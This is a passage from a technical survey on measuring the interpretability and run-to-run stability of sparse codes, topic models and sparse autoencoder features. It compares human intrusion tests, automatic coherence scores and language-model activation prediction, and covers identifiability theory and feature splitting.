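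| Templeton, fastText | Random | 31% | Faruqui's method 77%, Templeton's 80%, or 84% with labels |

Sparse codes scored higher than dense vectors in every experiment. The GloVe coordinates were close to unreadable. Judges' score on them was within the range that guessing on 300 questions would produce 95% of the time, about 15.5% to 24.5%. Judges also agreed more often on sparse codes. All three chose the same word in 47% of the questions about SPINE's codes for GloVe, compared with 22% for the original GloVe vectors.

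Templeton's atoms are labeled with words, which can serve as hints. A judge might see the hint "ant" above "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants". Hints raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, a statistically significant difference. Without hints, the lead over Faruqui's method was within the margin of error.

### Which scores can be compared

Faruqui's method scored 28%, 42%, 71% and 77% in the four rows, so scores from different experiments are not comparable. Several differences in procedure could explain the gap:

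- **Choice of coordinates.** Faruqui and colleagues tested the coordinates with the highest variance, which may be clearer than typical ones. Their dense vectors scored 57%, far above the dense vectors in the other experiments.
- **Number of atoms.** Subramanian and colleagues ran Faruqui's method with 1,000 atoms, while Templeton used 3,000.
- **Choice of words.** Templeton used only lowercase words from the 20,000 most frequent.
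- **Scoring.** Faruqui and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the three judges, while Subramanian and colleagues took the majority answer, or a random one of the three if all the judges disagreed. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent and evenly spread, the majority answer is right 72% of the time. The chance level stays at 20%.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but they can still favour one method. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE using an automatic coherence score that earlier research had found to correlate with human judgements, while keeping reconstruction error below a limit. For Faruqui's method, they used the settings that Faruqui and colleagues had recommended, which were based on a word-similarity test. The tuning, as well as the autoencoder, may therefore have contributed to SPINE's large lead.

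The test also uses only the words with the largest positive values on a dense coordinate, so a coordinate with a clear theme among its negative values would get no credit for that theme. This penalty is fair if the aim is to interpret the vector.

### An automatic score for sentences

Human judges are slow and expensive, and sentences take longer to read than words, so Trifonov and colleagues scored their sentence embeddings automatically. They removed common words such as "the" from each sentence, then measured the average similarity among a dimension's top ten sentences.

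They tried three measures of similarity. The first divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both, and the second is the cosine between their word counts. Both treat "car" and "truck" as unrelated. The third accounts for related meanings by measuring how far the words of one sentence would have to move in word2vec's space to match the words of the other. Its scores are negative distances, so higher means more similar.

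Trifonov and colleagues found that this third score matched their own impression of the dimensions. A dimension for surfing scored −1.47, and one for people, animals and things lying on something scored −2.32. A dimension they couldn't interpret scored −3.12, the same as random pairs of captions.

But another dimension scored −3.47, even though its ten sentences all begin with "there is a", a pattern a person would see at once. The program removed those three words before comparing the sentences, leaving only unrelated nouns such as "blender", "bear" and "clock". The score measures whether sentences share subject matter, not whether they share grammar or wording. It would probably also be too low for some of the BERT factors that Yun and colleagues found, such as the one for a list of nouns.

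### Predicting activations from a description

For SAE features, researchers often use another automatic method, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons. It has three steps:

1. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature, with the activation of every token, and writes a short description.
2. A second language model reads the description and new passages, and predicts the feature's activation on every token.
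3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

If the description is "legal terms", for instance, the second model should predict high activations for "lawyer" and "court" and zero for "went". Unlike a word-intrusion test, this method tests a specific claim about what the feature means and accounts for how strongly the feature responds.

A score can be low because the feature has no clear meaning, the first model described it badly, or the second model made poor predictions. For one feature of a small language model, the description "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data" scored only 0.38. The feature also responded to "£" and "€", so a description that mentioned currency symbols in general would probably have scored higher.

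### Sparse coding against other directions

In 2023, researchers on the project that produced Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper used this method to compare five kinds of directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model: SAE features, single neurons, random directions, principal components and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. GPT-4 wrote each description from five passages of 64 tokens, and GPT-3.5 predicted activations on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones.

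In an MLP layer, the SAE features scored higher than all the alternatives. Only about the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than single neurons. The researchers tested only 40 to 150 directions of each kind, starting with the leading principal components, which favoured PCA.

The negative biases of SAE features may also give them an advantage by removing weak, noisy activations. Giving neurons and random directions a similar threshold did not noticeably improve their combined scores. Without their biases, the SAE features still had a higher combined score than neurons and random directions, but their descriptions became almost useless for predicting activations in the random passages. The advantage therefore comes partly from the learned directions and partly from the thresholds.

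The results were less clear for the hidden states that the model passes from layer to layer. SAE features did no better than the states' individual coordinates on the combined score, but they did best on both the strongly activating and the random passages when the researchers scored these separately.

The discrepancy arises because some coordinates stay high throughout a passage. Suppose a coordinate's activations in one passage are 8, 6, 8 and 6, and the predictions are 8, 8, 6 and 6. In another passage, the activations are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the predictions are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correlation within each passage is zero, but across all eight tokens it is 0.94, because the predictions correctly distinguish the high passage from the low one. A description such as "text with many numbers" can therefore get a high combined score without explaining why one token activates the coordinate more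 than the next.

The study was small and preliminary. Its MLP dictionary had 2,048 features for 2,048 neurons, so it wasn't overcomplete. The study is evidence that sparse coding found more readable directions than the alternatives in one small model, but not that larger dictionaries would do as well.

### Intruders among passages

Paulo and Belrose returned to intruder tests in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2025). A judge, either a person or a language model, sees passages instead of words and picks out the one that doesn't activate the same feature as the others. Nobody has to write a description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score. In AxBench, inaccurate descriptions seemed to cause much of the features' poor performance at detection.

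An intruder test shows that a feature's passages have something recognisable in common, but not that anyone can put it into words, or that those words would predict the feature's activation on other passages. A researcher who wants to label thousands of features still needs to test the labels separately.

Girrbach and Akata's intruder scores for SAE-TM also differ, because they depend on the SAE, how its features are merged, and the learned word distributions.

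### Strong and weak activations

All these methods focus mainly on the examples that activate a component most strongly. In the Pythia study, GPT-4 received five passages from the 20, out of 50,000, that activated a feature most strongly. If a feature is active in 1% of passages, those 20 are 4% of the passages in which it is active, and it might have a different meaning in the rest.

To measure the difference, Trifonov and colleagues also calculated coherence for ten random sentences with non-zero values on each dimension. The table uses the word2vec-based score.

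| Vectors | Captions, top ten | Captions, random active | Dialogue, top ten | Dialogue, random active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| K-SVD, k = 15 | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| k-Sparse, k = 15 | −2.86 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −1.98 |
| Sparsemax, middle setting | −3.29 | −3.35 | −2.02 | −1.89 |

For captions, the top sentences of the K-SVD atoms beat random pairs by 0.26, but random active sentences beat random pairs by only 0.06. The k-Sparse network's margin fell less, from 0.26 to 0.11. Ten readable top sentences are therefore a poor guide to what a typical non-zero coefficient means.

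Sparsemax showed the opposite pattern on dialogue, where random active sentences were more coherent than the top ten. Trifonov and colleagues explain that Sparsemax values must sum to one, so a feature can have a high value because other features are absent rather than because it is strongly present.

Weak activations each add little to the vector, which is one reason to use the top examples, but they can outweigh strong activations in total. If a feature has an activation of 10 in 20 passages and 3 in another 480, the squared activations sum to 2,000 for the first group and 4,320 for the second. Drawing examples from the whole range of activations is better. The Pythia study did this in part by including random passages in the score, and intruder tests can do it by using passages with several activation strengths.

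### Automatic scores and language-model judges

Researchers justify automatic coherence scores by their correlation with human judgements, but a correlation found for one kind of model may not hold for another. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle et al., 2021) compared one classical and two neural topic models. The automatic scores favoured one model in cases where human ratings and word-intrusion tests showed no winner. Researchers had adopted the usual scores for classical models and had not checked them against human judgements for neural ones.

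Automatic scores are still useful for choosing settings when a researcher needs to compare hundreds of versions. Subramanian and colleagues used one to choose their settings, then relied on human judges for their main claim.

A language model given the same instructions as a human judge may reach its answers differently. It may find an intruder using statistics about which words often occur together. Word embeddings encode the same statistics, so a component could pass even if a person wouldn't see the connection between its words. A language model's training also covers more specialised vocabulary than most paid workers know, so it may identify themes that they would miss.

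Researchers therefore need to give people a sample of the same questions. Paulo and Belrose compared their automatic scores with human evaluations, and Zheng and colleagues' human study produced rankings similar to GPT-4.1's. Agreement on a ranking supports comparisons between methods, but it doesn't show that the judge is right about an individual component.

### Readable components and the network's computation

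A component can pass every test in this section without playing any part in a network's computation. The word-intrusion test needs only a ranked list of words, and Chang and colleagues first used it on topic models fitted to word counts, with no network involved. Predicting activations does involve the network's vectors, but it shows only that a feature responds to something recognisable, and later layers may not use that feature.

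Finding out whether a network uses a component requires an intervention, such as Shafran and colleagues' steering test. AxBench suggests that a component can be readable without being influential, since better detection did not bring better steering. A component that nobody can name may still affect the output, so an explanation that includes only readable components could leave out something important.

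How much this matters depends on the purpose. Researchers who use discourse atoms to study reports of violent deaths need topics that people can understand, whether or not word2vec uses those topics to predict words. In a linear classifier that takes the codes as input, the weights show exactly how each component affects the prediction. Templeton trained such a classifier on film reviews. The atoms "dreadful" and "horrible" had the largest negative weights, and "fabulous" had the largest positive one. The first atom without an obvious connection to sentiment was the 24th, "shall". Templeton notes that even here the word-intrusion test doesn't measure how well people understand the classifier as a whole.

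## Whether a second run finds the same components

A model can fit its data well and have readable components without being the only possible answer. Suppose a dictionary D and codes X reproduce the embeddings Y exactly. For any invertible matrix M,

Y = DX = (DM)(M⁻¹X),

so the atoms DM with the codes M⁻¹X fit equally well. Topic models have the same problem. Components are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Constraints such as sparsity and non-negativity rule out most choices of M, but they may still leave more than one.

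### Conditions for unique topics

*Learning Topic Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the matrix form of a topic model geometrically. The topics are the corners of a shape that encloses the word frequencies of all the documents, and several shapes can enclose the same frequencies.

Suppose a corpus contains only the words "money" and "river", and "money" makes up between 35% and 65% of each document. Two topics that give "money" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 can produce all these documents, with the first topic's share ranging from 25% to 75%. Two topics with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 can also produce them, with the first topic's share ranging from about 31% to 69%.

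One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that every topic has an anchor word, a word with non-zero probability in that topic and no other. Arora, Ge and Moitra used this assumption, called separability, in 2012. If "goalkeeper" has probability 0.01 in a football topic and zero elsewhere, its frequency in a document is 0.01 times the document's football weight. The anchor words' frequencies therefore give the topic weights up to scale. The frequency of any other word is a weighted sum of the anchor words' frequencies, and the coefficients give that word's probability in each topic, so learning the topics reduces to finding the anchor words. Assuming that each topic has at least one document devoted entirely to it also works, because every other document's word distribution is a mixture of the distributions in those documents.

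Chen and colleagues consider separability too strict because real topics often share keywords. They choose the enclosing shape with the smallest volume and prove it is unique under a weaker condition. With three topics, each document's mixture is a point in a triangle, and the documents must surround the triangle's inscribed circle, leaving some space around it toward the corners. Six documents that mix two topics in the ratio 70 to 30, one for each ordered pair of topics, meet this condition, although none is about a single topic. A ratio of two to one does not meet it, because an upside-down triangle of the same size encloses the six points equally well.

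The weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee of accuracy. For d documents of n words each, the error with anchor words is proportional to 1/√(nd). Chen and colleagues' bound is proportional to √(log(max(n, d))/n), so adding documents doesn't lower it. For 10,000 documents of 400 words, the two expressions are 0.0005 and 0.15, ignoring constant factors.

Their estimator is essentially LDA with all topic mixtures equally likely in advance, and they see this as a theoretical justification for LDA's success. LDA's prior can itself make the topics identifiable. If the mixtures come from a known distribution that covers every possible mixture, the topics are identifiable as long as none is a linear combination of the others. In practice, users choose the prior without knowing the true distribution.

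### Coherence and sample size for dictionaries

The coherence theorem guarantees recovery of a noiseless code with k active atoms if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the dictionary's mutual coherence. Valentin and colleagues point out that the lowest possible μ for a large dictionary in d dimensions is about 1/√d. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so μ is at least about 1/48, and the guarantee covers at most 24 atoms per embedding. A dictionary of only 4,096 atoms could have a coherence as low as 0.0138, which would raise the limit to 36.

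Learned dictionaries can be far from this ideal, as DB-KSVD's nearly parallel atoms show. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.99 lowers the bound to 1.005, however well separated the other atoms are, so the bound covers only codes that use one atom. Codes that use more atoms may still be correct, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Learning both the dictionary and the codes also requires enough data. Valentin and colleagues cite a minimum number of embeddings that depends on the square of the number of atoms and doubles when the noise variance doubles. This bound assumes that the non-zero coefficients and the noise are Gaussian.

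### One dictionary with different codes

Two runs could learn the same atoms and still describe an embedding differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms. In the earlier three-atom example, two different pairs of atoms reproduced the vector (1, 1) exactly.

Their proposed remedy uses the restricted isometry property, which requires Dx to have nearly the same length as x for every sparse code x. This means any small set of atoms must be nearly perpendicular to one another. There are too many sets to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for atoms active on the same embedding or on either of two embeddings. If the property holds, the reconstruction error is low, and the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, then two runs must produce nearly the same atoms and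 codes, up to order and sign.

One study trained SAEs with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights, and matched the atoms between runs. For top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.813. The number of features active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, was 0.398. If each run had 40 active features per embedding, about 23 would be the same. Allowing negative activations raised the cosine to 0.873 and the ratio to 0.631, or about 31 shared features out of 40.

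Adding a penalty that favours the isometry property lowered both figures, to 0.858 and 0.526. On DINOv2, the same penalty raised the overlap of active features from 0.524 to 0.585 but slightly reduced the similarity of the atoms. On synthetic data, by contrast, the full method made repeated runs almost identical. The results may differ because the theorem requires accurate reconstruction, and the SAEs reconstructed real embeddings much less accurately than synthetic data.

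### Repeated runs of K-SVD and LDA

Arora and colleagues settled on about 2,000 discourse atoms by comparing K-SVD runs from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a very close counterpart in the other, and merging the duplicates gave a combined dictionary of about the original size. They didn't report a percentage, so we can't directly compare the stability of their atoms with that of SAE features.

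Overlap between runs can help in choosing the number of components. Suppose the data have three equally common themes. A model with two components must combine two of the themes, and the three ways to do so are equally good. A model with four must split one theme, and the choice of which one is also arbitrary. A model with three has a single best solution, so its runs are more likely to find the same components.

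The same reasoning applies to the number of topics in LDA. Repeated LDA runs can disagree even when the best solution is unique, because both Gibbs sampling and Blei and colleagues' algorithm can settle on different local optima from run to run. To compare runs, researchers need to match topics by their word probabilities, since the order of the topics is arbitrary. A topic that appears in only one run is weak evidence of a theme in the corpus.

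### SAE features across random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

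By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and larger k, and higher after longer training. Very small SAEs can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE with five seeds and found that, on average, 93.3% of the features (14 of 15) matched between runs.

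A feature that doesn't recur may still be easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a detection test, but the feature had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its partner in the other SAE. The interpretability tests in the previous section wouldn't detect this failure to recur.

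In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They estimated that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

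| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. Longer training improved stability, but about 8% of the features in the top-k SAEs were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

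Unstable features also had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often activated on word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

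Checking whether features are stable across runs can expose a failure that automatic description scores do not reveal. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but their descriptions could still score highly. Stable features can still be wrong, because runs of the same method share its assumptions and can make the same mistakes.

### Shared planes and curved concepts

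Dictionary atoms can change between runs even when the subspace they span stays the same. Suppose a concept's embeddings lie evenly around a circle. Three atoms at 0°, 120° and 240° can reproduce every point exactly, with non-negative codes that use at most two atoms, and so can atoms at 60°, 180° and 300°. No atom in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any atom in the other. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the two runs share no atoms, although both sets span the correct plane.

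Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces. They also reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

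If a concept forms a circle or another curved shape, a single direction can't represent all of it. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, therefore replaced the weighted sum in an SAE's encoder with a quadratic function of the embedding y. For a plane with perpendicular axes u and v of length one, such a function is

(u · y)² + (v · y)².

If y is (3, 4) in the plane, the result is 25, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. The function therefore detects the plane without favouring any direction in it. A drawback is that y and −y give the same result.

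In the language model Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues found a component that responds to years, and another that separates "for example" and "for instance" from other uses of "for". They chose these examples by hand, but also report that components built from several squared terms improved reconstruction in language models. Versions of the autoencoder with different assumptions about shape recovered the same subspace from different dictionary entries, so this method also doesn't guarantee unique components.

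Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, ask what remains identifiable when hidden variables produce the data through an unknown nonlinear function. In general, the individual variables are not identifiable, but certain groups of them are. Suppose variables 1 and 2 affect one set of measurements, while variables 2 and 3 affect another. The theory guarantees that a suitable model can separate all three variables from one another. If the pattern of dependencies is varied enough, the model can identify every variable. To find such a solution, Zheng, Li and colleagues add a penalty that favours models with few dependencies.

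This result is hard to apply to embeddings in superposition. The function must be smooth and reversible, which rules out having more variables than measurements. The method also relies on each variable affecting only some of the measurements. If the measurements are the coordinates of an embedding, a rotation can make every variable affect all of them, leaving no separate groups to identify.

### Feature splitting and the number of topics

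In a larger SAE, several narrow features may replace a broad feature from a smaller one, which is called feature splitting. For example, suppose the embeddings are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and each can use only one active atom. A one-atom dictionary does best with (1, 0), which represents what the embeddings have in common. A two-atom dictionary can point one atom at each embedding, which reduces the error to zero but removes the common atom.

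Allowing two active atoms per embedding doesn't necessarily recover the broad atom (1, 0). Combined with (0, 1) and (0, −1), it also fits both embeddings perfectly, with coefficients of 1 and 0.5. But an L1 penalty would favour the narrow atoms, because with them each embedding needs one coefficient of 1.12 instead of two that sum to 1.5.

Topic models have a similar trade-off. A model with 20 topics might have one for sport, while a model with 200 might have separate topics for football, tennis and horse racing. The better choice depends on how much detail the researcher needs. The analogy isn't exact, because more weight on a football topic leaves less for a general sport topic, while a general SAE feature and a specific one can both be fully active on the same token. However, Paulo and Belrose describe cases in which a feature for the word "lion" can prevent a general feature for words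 starting with "L" from activating.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that splitting is often temporary. They assume that a model builds its embeddings from a fixed set of true atoms, using at most K at a time. They prove that if the inputs contain varied enough combinations of these atoms, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every embedding must sometimes use at least 2K atoms. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common true atoms, and larger dictionaries recover more of the true atoms. A broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows should therefore return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad and the narrow features.

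Tests of these predictions used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes. In three hierarchies, covering word prefixes, geography and species, the largest or second-largest SAEs recovered features best at every level. Some broad features became harder to find as the SAEs grew and then easier again, as the theory predicts.

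These results are evidence against the view that larger SAEs simply replace broad features with narrow ones. They are weaker evidence for a unique set of true atoms, since about 30% of the features didn't persist and common patterns could recur without being the model's basic units. The theory also requires a suitable number of active features per embedding (K), but nobody knows the true K for a real model.
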